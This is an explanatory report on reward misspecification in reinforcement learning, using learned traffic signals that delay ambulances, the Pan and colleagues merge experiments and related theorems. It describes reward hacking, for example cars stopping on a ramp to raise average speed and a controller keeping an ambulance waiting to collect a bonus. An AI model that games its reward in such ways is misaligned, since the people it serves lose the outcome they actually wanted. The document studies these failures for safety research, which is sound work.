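A decision-maker can put the routine objective first even when it has been told about an ambulance. In one trial, GPT-4 received a description of the junction and instructions to reason step by step, but no traffic rules. It identified the emergency vehicle but still favoured the movement with the most vehicles. When given hints that included the priority of emergency vehicles, it let the vehicle through. These are single illustrated cases, so they don't establish how often either result would occur.

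### When the options score the same

The reward is indifferent between two actions only when they happen to earn the same amount. If one car is waiting on the north-south road instead of twelve, a green light for either road saves five vehicle-seconds, so the reward is the same whether the ambulance or the car goes first.

When two actions earn the same reward, something else has to determine which one the controller takes. The mathematical model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) numbers the possible results in advance, and the agent takes the lowest-numbered of the best. Ordinary code often does much the same by returning the first of several equal maximums. Exact ties are rare in a trained network, because small errors in its estimates give different values to options that are worth the same. Pang and colleagues' policy network gives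 each phase a probability, but the reward does not push those probabilities towards an even split when two phases are equally good.

The outcome is therefore arbitrary but not random, and it may be the same every time. It may depend on the order of the phases in the code or on an accident of training. An engineer can check by swapping the two vehicles. If the controller released the ambulance in the original arrangement but releases the car after the swap, it was favouring the road rather than the ambulance.

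Indifference is easy to fix. Once the policy can observe the ambulance, any extra weight on the ambulance's waiting time makes releasing it the better choice. To release the ambulance ahead of the twelve cars, someone has to work out how large the weight must be to outweigh their combined waiting time.

### When the reward pays for the harm

Now suppose that police have closed the road beyond the junction and that the reward counts the vehicles that pass through. Every car the controller sends towards the closure raises its score, at least until the queue backs up to the junction, but nobody benefits. In the ambulance example, the reward measured something worth having, because the drivers of the twelve cars did save time.

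The repairs also differ. The ambulance case needs a new reward term to weigh against ordinary waiting, whereas the closure case needs a change to the existing vehicle count so that it no longer rewards sending cars down a blocked road. A self-driving car's penalty for changing lanes has the same fault as the vehicle count, because it discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

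Even a small reward for the wrong thing can determine what an agent does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent with a final goal worth a large reward, $M$, and an intermediate state on the way to it. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in a common state, which lowers its average reward. If the written reward also slightly rewards the intermediate state, the agent can stay there and collect an average of $M/20$, which is more than it would average by going on to the goal. The paper describes this error as conflating reward with value, because the intermediate state is valuable for where it leads but the designer has rewarded it as an end in itself.

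A reward term meant to help ambulances could end up delaying them. Suppose a designer adds a bonus for every step in which an approaching ambulance has an empty lane ahead of it. Because the bonus ends when the ambulance leaves, a controller could clear the lane, keep the light red and collect the bonus for as long as the ambulance sat at the stop line.

### Cars that stop on the ramp

In the highway merge by Pan and colleagues, larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, and a reward for average speed favored this harmful behavior. In the simulator, called Flow, the other cars followed a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they could but slowing down when they got too close to the car ahead. For each car it controlled, the policy observed the position and speed of that car and of the cars just in front and behind, and set the car's acceleration.

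The true objective covered gentle acceleration as well as short commutes. A higher average speed does not always mean shorter commutes. Suppose nineteen cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone slows to 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If the ramp car stops and the other nineteen continue at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the ramp car never finishes its commute.

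When Pan and colleagues increased the size of the network past a certain point, the policies suddenly switched from merging to blocking the ramp, and the written reward rose sharply while the true reward fell sharply. The researchers call this a phase transition, and it means that steady results from smaller networks are a poor guide to how larger ones will behave. Their example of acceptable behaviour in this task came from a network with a single layer of just four hidden units.

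The reward in the merge example was one of nine faulty rewards tested across traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. The faults were of three types.

| Type | What is wrong with the written reward | Example from traffic | Cases | Cases in which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It covers the right concerns but gives them the wrong importance. | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
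| Ontological | It uses a different measure for the same concept. | Average speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | It applies the measure to only part of the area or period that matters. | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 |

The true reward fell with larger networks in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five, behaviour changed suddenly as the reward fell. The exception was the glucose task, where the designers had used health risk instead of the patient's costs.

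The tally is weak evidence of how often leaving out a rare event does damage, because most of these rewards substitute, misweight or narrow a term rather than omit one, and their faults were present in every run, while an ambulance appears in very few. The clearest omission is the pandemic reward without political cost, which Pan and colleagues classify as ontological. The scope fault is the most similar to leaving out a rare event, since a reward that works only in ordinary traffic measures the right thing over too narrow a range of conditions.

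Some of the findings do carry over. Pan and colleagues found that better optimisation did not fix the problem, and they tested this in several ways besides increasing network size. In traffic, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training also lowered it, after an initial period in which both rewards rose. In the pandemic task, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, but the true reward fell slightly. At the junction with twelve cars, a better estimate of the queue would likewise make the controller hold the ambulance more reliably.

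Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the training reward and the true reward over 30 runs per policy. In most of the tasks it was clearly positive, even where the policy did badly on the true reward. Only the merge task with the speed reward had a negative correlation. If the training reward omitted a rare event, the two rewards could agree almost perfectly, because most sets of 30 runs would contain no such event.

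They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On the merge task with the speed reward, the three detectors scored between 53 and 71 percent, where guessing scores 50. Each scored below 60 percent on at least one task. An omission from the reward would be even harder to detect this way, because it doesn't show in ordinary traffic.

The sudden drop applies less well to signal controllers. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the stopped cars by noting that human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. By maximising speed, the policy moved into situations where speed no longer correlated with good results. A signal controller can hold up an ambulance without discovering any new behaviour, so a small network will do it as readily as a large one.

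### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute raises the person's utility $U$. A robot optimises a proxy utility that covers only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The physically possible states $s$ are those with $C(s) \le 0$. Raising any attribute increases $C(s)$, so once $C(s)$ reaches 0, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute $i$ also has a minimum value, $b_i$.

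Suppose cars and pedestrians at a junction share 60 seconds of green in each cycle, and the reward covers only the cars. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy reward ends up at its minimum. Applied to the junction, the proof is that if pedestrians still had a second more than their minimum, moving that second to the cars would raise the proxy reward, so the optimisation could not have finished.

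A low value for one attribute is not necessarily a disaster. The second theorem gives the condition under which it becomes one. For every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

must be compact, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or unacceptable. If so, then for any level $u$, however low, full optimisation of any incomplete proxy drives utility to $u$ or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem also runs the other way: without compactness, the guarantee of harm fails.

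When the condition holds, it is usually because of diminishing returns. The first extra seconds of green help drivers a lot and later ones help less, while each second taken from pedestrians continues to hurt them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the system eventually leaves them worse off than at the start.

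Real traffic signals limit this damage when their hardware enforces a minimum green time for pedestrians. If that minimum is long enough, the second theorem no longer guarantees a disaster.

The theorems fit an ambulance badly because their model assumes that the world changes only through what the robot does, and the controller doesn't cause the ambulance to arrive. A designer could try to fix this by treating "prompt passage for ambulances" as the omitted attribute. The first theorem's reasoning does apply while an ambulance is waiting at a red light, since delaying it by five seconds saves the cars 60 vehicle-seconds. For the rest of the day, there is no ambulance to delay. The proof also assumes that giving up some of an omitted attribute always makes room for more of another, but on an empty street the ambulance may get its green light without delaying anyone. The total harm is also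 limited by how many ambulances come and how long the policy can hold them, so further optimisation cannot make it grow indefinitely.

Rare events that the controller helps to cause are different. A self-driving car can trade a little safety margin for speed on every metre of every trip. If the reward includes speed but not the margin, the pressure that the theorems describe is always present, even though collisions may be very rare.

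The paper's remedies also work for some omissions and not others. One is to have the robot leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This protects a vase in the robot's path but doesn't help a waiting ambulance, whose delay grows even if the controller changes nothing. Another is for a person to revise the proxy at regular intervals, which works only if the world changes slowly compared with the person's reactions. An ambulance may have come and gone before the next revision.

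Neth (2026), in *against proxy*, disputes the theorem's condition and argues that two other conditions better capture the failure of proxies. Neth also objects that the model covers only proxies that leave out attributes, although a proxy could include them all in simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report this objection and study rewards that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates.

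They assume that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, and call a state efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that some reward of this kind will lower human value to $\eta$ or below exactly when at least one efficient state has a human value of $\eta$ or below. In their example, the number of meals and customer satisfaction both matter, but a restaurant's AI system sacrifices satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

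Giving an ambulance term too little weight is a small example of the same fault. The theorem shows that such bad rewards exist, but not how often designers write them.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Cross and colleagues also show that a small error in the value function can make a powerful optimiser choose a disastrous outcome. In their railway example, an agent can set two switches in four ways, one of which makes two trains collide. Its value function matches the human one on the other three settings but scores the collision highest, so the agent chooses the collision. This danger arises only when the agent can bring about the state that its objective misvalues, and a traffic-signal controller can't cause an ambulance to arrive.

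Marklund and colleagues put a number on how much a designer would have to specify to be safe from such errors. Their model has a very capable agent that knows its environment and picks whatever policy scores best on the written reward $\hat r$. The true reward is $r^*$. For performance to stay above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the written reward must carry at least this much information about the true one:

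$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

$p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that the agent can bring about outcome $o$ if it tries, averaged over possible environments. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best objective unrelated to what people want. The divergence $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the threshold lies above $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$. If the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is at most one in a million for every outcome, the designer has to convey about 2.3 million bits.

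The proof assumes that knowing the reward for one outcome reveals nothing about the reward for any other, which is unrealistic. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

These results apply only indirectly to omitted events, because they concern all the gaps in an objective together and don't show that leaving out any particular event leads to catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues say that a designer can usually patch a failure after identifying it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The same difficulty arises in listing rare events at a junction. But in their model the danger comes from great competence and random behaviour is safe, whereas a traffic signal can do harm without being competent, since an ambulance can get stuck at one that runs on a simple timer.

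A later paper by the same researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offers a definition and proves no theorem about omission. The earlier paper had measured catastrophe partly by what a capable agent would achieve with an unrelated goal. The researchers came to see that as a weakness, because it depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. The new definition uses two other reference points. The baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the expected return of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world whose state is random at every step. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

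$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

At $\eta = 1$, the agent has undone everything that made the existing world better than an arbitrary one. For a junction, the baseline would be the signal plan that the learned controller replaces. Suppose that plan has a value of 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A learned controller gains 5 by shortening queues and loses 8, on average, by delaying ambulances. Its value is 97, so it is catastrophic only to degree $\eta = 0.03$. If ambulances were half as common, the average loss would be 4 and the value would be 101. The controller would then count as an improvement, even though it would delay each ambulance just as long.

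The same averaging affects a current definition of reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' work, classes a policy trained on a correlated proxy as hacking if it earns less true reward than a reference policy. If the old signal plan is the reference, the controller worth 97 counts as hacking its reward and the one worth 101 does not, even though both treat an ambulance the same way.

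## Why a rare event is hard to learn even when it is rewarded

Suppose the junction controller's reward now includes a large enough penalty for every second an ambulance waits, and a detector marks ambulances in the policy's observations. Training may still produce a controller that holds ambulances at a red light, because the algorithm learns from examples, and very few of them include an ambulance.

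### A hundred ambulances in ten million decisions

If a controller makes a decision every five seconds and an ambulance arrives once in every 100,000 decisions, an ambulance comes about every six days. A training run of ten million decisions covers 19 months of traffic and contains about 100 ambulances, or 25 on each of the four approaches. The right response also depends on how heavy the traffic is, and with five levels of traffic, each combination of approach and level has about five examples.

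Those five examples also have to show what happens under each of the four phases. That averages 1.25 tries per phase if they are spread evenly, and by chance about 29 percent of the options would never be tried. In practice the spread is uneven, because most algorithms usually take the action that currently looks best and only sometimes pick one at random. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) describes a signal controller trained in simulation, where the share of random decisions soon falls to one in ten. At that rate, random choice would give the ambulance's phase a green light in only two or three of the 100 cases.

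A neural network can make up for some of this by applying what it learns on one approach to the others. But the same network also has to handle ordinary traffic, which provides nearly all of its training data.

### How routine traffic dominates the estimate

Many RL algorithms estimate the *value* of each action, meaning the return the controller can expect after taking it. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error of these estimates. Suppose the network overestimates the value of holding an ambulance by 100. The squared error is 10,000, but it affects one decision in 100,000, so it adds only 0.1 to the average. An error of about 0.3 on every ordinary decision would add as much. Slightly better queue forecasts can therefore reduce the average error as much as correcting a serious mistake about ambulances.

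Precautions are especially hard to learn because they use resources every day but help only when the event occurs. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies mobile computing services that run on servers near their users. An operator can keep a backup on a second server in case the first one fails. If failures occur at their natural rate during training, the algorithm may settle on a policy without backups because storing them appears to cost more than it saves. That policy is correct if failures do little enough damage, but an algorithm trained on too few failures lacks the data to determine whether this is true.

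### One large penalty and a noisy average

Suppose a controller receives one penalty of 1,000 for each ambulance it holds, and before training it holds every one. If one decision in 100,000 involves an ambulance, the average penalty is 0.01 per decision. About 99 percent of 1,000-decision batches contain no penalty, so their average is 0. A batch with one ambulance has an average of 1, which is 100 times the true average.

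The typical error in such an average is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the true value, where $k$ is the number of events seen. That is 10 percent for 100 ambulances, 20 percent for 25 and 45 percent for five. A larger penalty does not change this fraction. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 can change which action scores best, but it multiplies both the average and the noise by ten.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, make a similar argument about the gradient, which is the direction in which training should change the network's weights to improve its score. Training estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples. Liu and Feng compare the variance of this estimate, $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$, with the variance of one that keeps only the contributions from the rare event, $\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}$. If the event has probability $p$, then under their assumptions

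$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \;\ge\; 10^{\,r}\,\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}, \qquad r = -\log_{10} p$$

For the ambulance, $r$ is 5, so ordinary traffic makes the variance at least 100,000 times as large.

The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that their squared contributions are typically as large as those of rare examples. Liu and Feng say the assumption about squared contributions fits best at the start of training, when the network's weights are random. For a signal controller, the assumption about average contributions fits best near the end, when the policy already handles ordinary traffic and more examples of it add only noise. Liu and Feng regard neither assumption as strictly necessary in practice, but the factor of 100,000 is a rough guide at best.

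They also conclude that the variance grows exponentially with $r$, unless the variance of the rare-only estimate shrinks just as fast. It does shrink if individual contributions stay about the same size, because a rarer event takes up fewer places in the batch. The noise then stays roughly constant while the signal gets weaker, which is just as bad for learning. Ignoring ordinary examples removes their noise but doesn't increase the number of ambulances in the batch.

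It is also hard to decide which examples count as the rare event. Liu and Feng (2022), in a preprint with the same title, point out that a car needs to train on near misses as well as crashes, so that training can compare the penalty for crashing with the reward for avoiding a crash. Similarly, a signal controller needs examples of ambulances it let through promptly as well as ones it held.

Some algorithms learn more from the same data. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates each estimate using the estimate for the next step. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that one form of TD learning can predict rare events far more efficiently than averaging over whole runs, at least when the policy is fixed and the number of states is finite. This should help most when a rare event follows a series of more common steps that the algorithm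 can learn separately, which is not the case when an ambulance appears without warning.

### Forgetting between ambulances

Many algorithms keep recent decisions in a replay memory and train on random samples from it. Rodrigues and Azevedo use a memory of 10,000 observations. With one ambulance per 100,000 decisions, a memory of that size would contain no ambulance about 90 percent of the time.

If the algorithm draws 32 stored decisions at every step, it will train on the ambulance about 32 times before newer decisions replace it in the memory. It will then train on nearly three million ordinary decisions before the next ambulance arrives. Because the same network weights handle both cases, those updates can undo what the network learned about the ambulance. A larger memory keeps the example longer, but ambulances still make up only one in 100,000 samples.

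### Training on simulated incidents

The most direct remedy is to make the event much more common in the simulator than on the street. Rodrigues and Azevedo did this for road incidents at a four-way junction, using traffic data from a real junction with the same layout. Each training episode covered four hours, and they repeated each experiment ten times. In one scenario, no vehicles arrived from the east for two hours, as if the road were blocked. In the other, an incident obstructed 50 metres of the left-most lanes on that approach for two hours.

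A controller trained only on ordinary traffic did much worse in the partial obstruction, and travel times almost tripled in extreme cases. Controllers trained on the incidents did better than both conventional systems in the comparison. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

| Scenario | Fixed timings | Signals that respond to detectors | RL controller trained on the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
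| No traffic from the east | 311 | 227 | 197 |
| Partly obstructed approach | 402 | 324 | 258 |

The incidents filled half of every episode, and the controllers were trained and tested on the same scenario. The results therefore show that a controller can learn to handle an incident that is common in training, but not that it could learn from incidents at their natural rate. The reward needed no new term because it already measured queues, which incidents lengthen.

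Rodrigues and Azevedo treated sensor failures in the same way. In one test, each lane's sensor had a 1 percent chance of failing at every step and, once it had failed, a 5 percent chance of recovering, so about 16 percent of readings were missing. Average travel time was 202 seconds with working sensors. When sensors failed during both training and testing, it rose to 315 seconds, but only to 222 when the researchers also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout probably helped because it stops the network from relying too heavily on any one input.

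Simulated events have to be realistic, but Chen and colleagues note that no simulator matches reality perfectly. One common method takes ordinary traffic and changes another vehicle's path so that it threatens the car under test. According to *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), that vehicle tends to become unrealistically aggressive or cause no danger unless it is already close. *ScenePilot* (2026) instead trains a second policy to create hazardous encounters. It used 400,000 simulated steps across eight scenarios to train a network that predicts risk.

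Too many dangers can also distort training. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy against an adversary that tries to make it crash. They argue that earlier adversarial training did not reflect how rare real dangers are, so they limit how much their adversary can interfere and focus its attacks on critical moments.

### Expecting emergencies too often

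Suppose a designer raises the frequency of ambulances in the simulator from one decision in 100,000 to one in ten. With a perfect detector, this has little effect on whether the controller holds or releases an ambulance at the stop line, because the detector has already registered it. But the change skews decisions that depend on how likely an ambulance is.

For example, keeping a lane clear might reduce the controller's reward by 5 per decision but avoid the penalty of 1,000 whenever an ambulance came. On the street, this precaution avoids an average penalty of 0.01 per decision, so it isn't worth taking. In the altered simulation, it avoids an average penalty of 100 per decision, so the controller learns to keep the lane clear all day.

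An imperfect detector causes a similar error. Suppose it recognises 99 percent of ambulances and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 ordinary decisions. An alarm would be correct only about 9 percent of the time on the street, but more than 99.9 percent of the time in the altered simulation, so the controller would learn to treat an alarm as almost certain proof of an ambulance. On the street, it would then stop the busy road for about ten false alarms per real ambulance, although in the earlier worked example, releasing the northern arm was worthwhile only if the chance of a real ambulance was above 32 percent.

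### Weighting the examples back to their true frequency

Importance weighting keeps the extra examples but corrects for their altered frequency. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, multiply what the algorithm learns from each simulated step by a weight:

$$w = \begin{cases} \varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon & \text{if the event occurs} \\ (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

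Here $\varepsilon$ is the true probability of the event and $\hat\varepsilon$ is its probability in the simulator. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and $\hat\varepsilon = 0.1$, a step on which an ambulance arrives has a weight of 0.0001 and any other step has a weight of about 1.11. In 10,000 simulated decisions, about 1,000 ambulances arrive. If each costs 1,000, the unweighted average is 100 per decision and the weighted average is

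$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 1{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.01,$$

which is correct. With 1,000 events, the typical error is about 3 percent, compared with 10 percent for ten million decisions at the natural rate.

Frank and colleagues' algorithm also adjusts $\hat\varepsilon$ during training, so that the event appears in proportion to its share of the estimated value. They tested it on small random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which had a probability of 0.001. The rare event gave a positive reward of about 10,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary step. They gave ordinary TD learning 2,300 real steps for every step they counted, enough for a 90 percent chance of seeing the event, but it still did worse than their algorithm over 70 runs.

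Their second test was a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days, and undelivered traffic brought large penalties. The algorithm eventually simulated each link failing about once every 54 days, or 27 times as often. Its estimate of the network's value converged quickly, while the estimates from ordinary TD learning were noisy and took much longer to reach the same value.

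Both tests only measured how good a fixed policy was and did not try to improve it. The method also requires designers to know the event's true probability, and it assumes that the controller's actions do not affect whether the event happens. That assumption holds for the arrival of an ambulance but not for a crash that a self-driving car helps to cause.

Siew and colleagues extended the method to learning a policy. They prove that their basic algorithm converges to the best policy for the true failure rate, even though it trains on a higher rate. In their simulations, it cut the costs of server failures, while ordinary RL did not learn to avoid them.

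The main drawback of weighting is that the weights multiply when an algorithm corrects whole runs instead of single steps. At the rates above, a run of 100 decisions without an ambulance has a weight of about 38,000, but only about one run in 38,000 has no ambulance. Nearly all the others have a weight close to zero, so the average depends on runs that rarely occur. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work showing that weighting states instead of whole runs can greatly reduce this variance. Testers face the same problem when they use importance weighting to estimate how often a finished policy fails, as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) do in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*.

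### Replaying the few examples more often

When designers can't simulate more events, they can train more often on the ones they have. Prioritised replay samples stored decisions according to how wrong the network's estimates for them were. If decision $i$ has priority $p_i$ and the memory holds $N$ decisions, its chance of selection $P_i$ and its correction weight $\omega_i$ are

$$P_i = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{1}{(N P_i)^{\beta}}$$

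The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly priority affects sampling, and $\beta$ controls how fully the weight corrects for it. Suppose a memory of 10,000 decisions contains one ambulance with a priority of 50, and every other decision has a priority of 1. With both settings at 1, the algorithm selects the ambulance about 50 times as often as under random sampling but gives each update about a fiftieth of the weight. The ambulance has the same total influence as under random sampling, spread over more and smaller updates.

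In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) tested this on a simulated car, using 1,300 scenarios from real traffic recordings. Besides its reward, the car had a cost for collision risk and a limit on the total cost. The cost was usually close to zero, with occasional spikes, so they based replay priority partly on errors in estimating it. They trained each version for 1.5 million steps and tested it on 75 new scenarios. The table shows the average risk to other road users, with and without prioritised replay.

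| Cost limit | Cost counts everyone's risk: with / without | Cost counts only the car's own risk: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 / 0.165 | 0.099 / 0.154 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 / 0.139 | 0.157 / 0.128 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 / 0.134 | 0.119 / 0.176 |

Prioritised replay lowered the risk in five of the six comparisons and raised it in the other. The results varied so much within each group that the smaller differences may be due to chance. All the versions earned similar rewards in training, so a designer who looked only at the reward would not have noticed that some had failed to learn about risk.

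An algorithm that replays the same 25 ambulance arrivals a thousand times in training still has only 25 examples, and it may learn details of them that don't apply to the next arrival.

### Black swans in an unchanging world

So far the designers have known about the event and given it the right value, but people can also misjudge the event itself. Researchers usually attribute black swans, which are rare events that carry a very high risk, to a changing environment. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that black swans can also occur in an unchanging environment if people misperceive both how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

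In their formal definition, a state and action with true reward $R$ and true probability $P$ form a black swan of this kind if

$$R - u(R) < -C \quad\text{and}\quad 0 < P < \epsilon, \text{ although people perceive } P \text{ as } 0.$$

The function $u$ gives the reward as people perceive it, $C$ is a large constant, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The event is thus much worse than people believe, and it can happen even though they think it can't.

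Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, more data does not fix this. As an agent gathers experience through the distorted perception, its estimates converge on the perceived world, which still differs from the real one. When perception is correct, a shortage of ambulances in training becomes less of a problem as training continues.

Their main example is the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008. They say that in the 72 hours before it, only investors' perception of the bank changed, while an official measure of its ability to absorb losses stayed the same. This illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't test it, and another of their examples seems to contradict it. They say most people would pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10. Those people give a rare loss too much weight, but under the hypothesis they would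 give it none. The hypothesis is more plausible for events that nobody has pointed out.

A misperception of this kind can cause an omission, since a designer who thinks ambulances never use a junction has no reason to write a reward term for them. A designer may also know how often ambulances come and that a delay can harm a patient, but still copy a reward function that leaves ambulances out. Adding the term corrects the reward in that case. But a designer who adds the term while still believing that ambulances never come will probably leave them out of the training traffic, so the policy will never encounter the penalty.

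## Emergency vehicles at learned traffic signals

Cities used preemption, a hand-written rule that gives emergency vehicles green lights, long before anyone trained a signal controller. A learned controller may replace this rule, or the rule may stay in place and override the controller when an emergency vehicle approaches. Leaving ambulances out of the reward function does far more damage if the controller has replaced the rule.

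### How preemption works

The process has five steps, according to the National Academies' *Preferential Treatment*, a chapter of the US *Signal Timing Manual* (2015):

1. A device on the approaching vehicle sends a request to the junction.
2. The signal controller chooses how to change the lights, for example by extending the current green or cutting a red short.
3. It ends every conflicting green safely and gives the vehicle's approach a green light.
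4. It holds that green until the vehicle has passed or a timer runs out. Movements that don't cross the vehicle's path can continue.
5. It usually serves the approaches that lost out, then goes back to the normal plan.

When the manual appeared, the most widely used detectors responded to an infrared strobe on the vehicle. These detectors need a clear line of sight, so bad weather, a bend in the road or a leafy tree can block them. GPS systems avoid that problem but can lose the satellite signal among tall buildings. Microphones that pick up a siren need no new equipment on the vehicle, though they give less precise control. Some fire stations have a button that starts the sequence before the engine leaves. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) also describes newer systems that use vehicle-location technology and dispatch software instead of a transmitter on each vehicle.

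Early detection matters because the lights can't change at once. At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle detected 200 metres away reaches the stop line in about 14 seconds. In that time the controller may have to finish a minimum green, let pedestrians finish crossing, show a yellow light and clear the cars waiting ahead of the vehicle.

Preemption also has faults. Most controllers store a request until they serve it, so a defective detector can trigger preemption for a vehicle that isn't there. Two emergency vehicles on crossing roads get green lights in order of arrival, and a train takes priority over both. The Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT, 2021) reminds emergency drivers that they must still make sure the junction is clear before entering it.

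Not every junction or emergency vehicle has preemption. In Texas, according to TxDOT's *Preemption by Emergency Vehicles*, agencies typically use it next to fire stations and on routes that emergency vehicles often take. The National Academies add that many places reserve it for fire trucks, because frequent requests would disrupt traffic too much. Ambulances and police cars typically carry no transmitter, since they are smaller and can get around other vehicles more easily. A designer who leaves ambulances out of a reward function on the assumption that preemption handles them may therefore be wrong, even at a junction where preemption works perfectly.

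### The cost to other traffic

Neighbouring signals often share a clock so that cars released by one green light reach the next junction as it turns green. Preemption breaks this coordination by abruptly ending the current timing plan (Xu, 2021). The National Academies estimate that recovery takes one to five signal cycles, or up to nearly seven minutes with an 80-second cycle.

*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (Su, Deng and Sun, 2026) cites an estimate that each poorly coordinated preemption delays a vehicle on the crossing road by an extra 18 to 32 seconds. *EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect over a whole simulated network. Sending one emergency vehicle through fixed-time signals with preemption raised the average travel time of all vehicles by 5 to 10 percent, depending on the road layout and traffic.

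Some transit agencies once used preemption for buses, and most gave it up because of this disruption. Buses now more often get signal priority, which lengthens a green or shortens a red without breaking the coordination between junctions. Some cities use priority for emergency vehicles too.

### SignalClaw's test on a simulated grid

Lei and colleagues compared preemption with a learned controller in their SignalClaw experiments of April 2026. In scenario E1, an ambulance sets off every 300 seconds on a random route through a grid of 16 junctions, which gives about 12 ambulances in an hour-long run. In E2, one sets off every 120 seconds, which gives about 30. They ran each scenario with five random seeds, which changed departure times and routes.

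Four of the controllers did not account for ambulances: the deep Q-network (DQN), trained for 200 episodes on ordinary traffic; a fixed timer with a cycle of about 80 seconds; MaxPressure; and PI-Light. MaxPressure is a rule that gives the green light to the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. PI-Light is a program that searches for a short formula to score each phase.

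SignalClaw is a set of short programs that a language model wrote in advance and revised over 30 rounds of simulation. When a detector reports an ambulance within 200 metres, a fixed priority order gives the emergency program control of the junction. Lei and colleagues chose that program mainly for low ambulance delay, which made up 60 percent of its score, while ordinary delay made up 25 percent and queue length 15 percent.

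They also tested plain preemption with the same detector. Preemption switches the signals immediately to the phase the ambulance needs, and MaxPressure controls the signals the rest of the time. The table gives mean delays in seconds.

| Controller | E1: all vehicles | E1: ambulances | E2: all vehicles | E2: ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | 48.5 | 385.2 | 50.2 | 425.8 |
| MaxPressure | 14.2 | 42.3 | 15.1 | 72.3 |
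| PI-Light | 9.8 | 55.2 | 10.5 | 78.5 |
| DQN | 11.3 | 78.5 | 12.1 | 95.3 |
| SignalClaw | 11.5 | 14.7 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| Plain preemption | 14.8 | 0.8 | 17.2 | 0.5 |

The failure did not show up in average delay. In E1, the DQN had a slightly lower average delay than SignalClaw, and PI-Light had the lowest, but ambulances waited more than five times as long under the DQN as under SignalClaw. In a hypothetical run with 3,000 vehicles, 12 of them ambulances, cutting the ambulances' delay from 78.5 to 14.7 seconds would lower the overall average by about a quarter of a second. The DQN's average varied much more than that from seed to seed, with a standard deviation of 2.1 seconds.

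The fixed timer delayed ambulances for more than six minutes, so learning did not create the problem. In the simulation, replacing the timer with this DQN cut ambulance delay by about 80 percent, and a city that made the same change might reasonably have called it a success.

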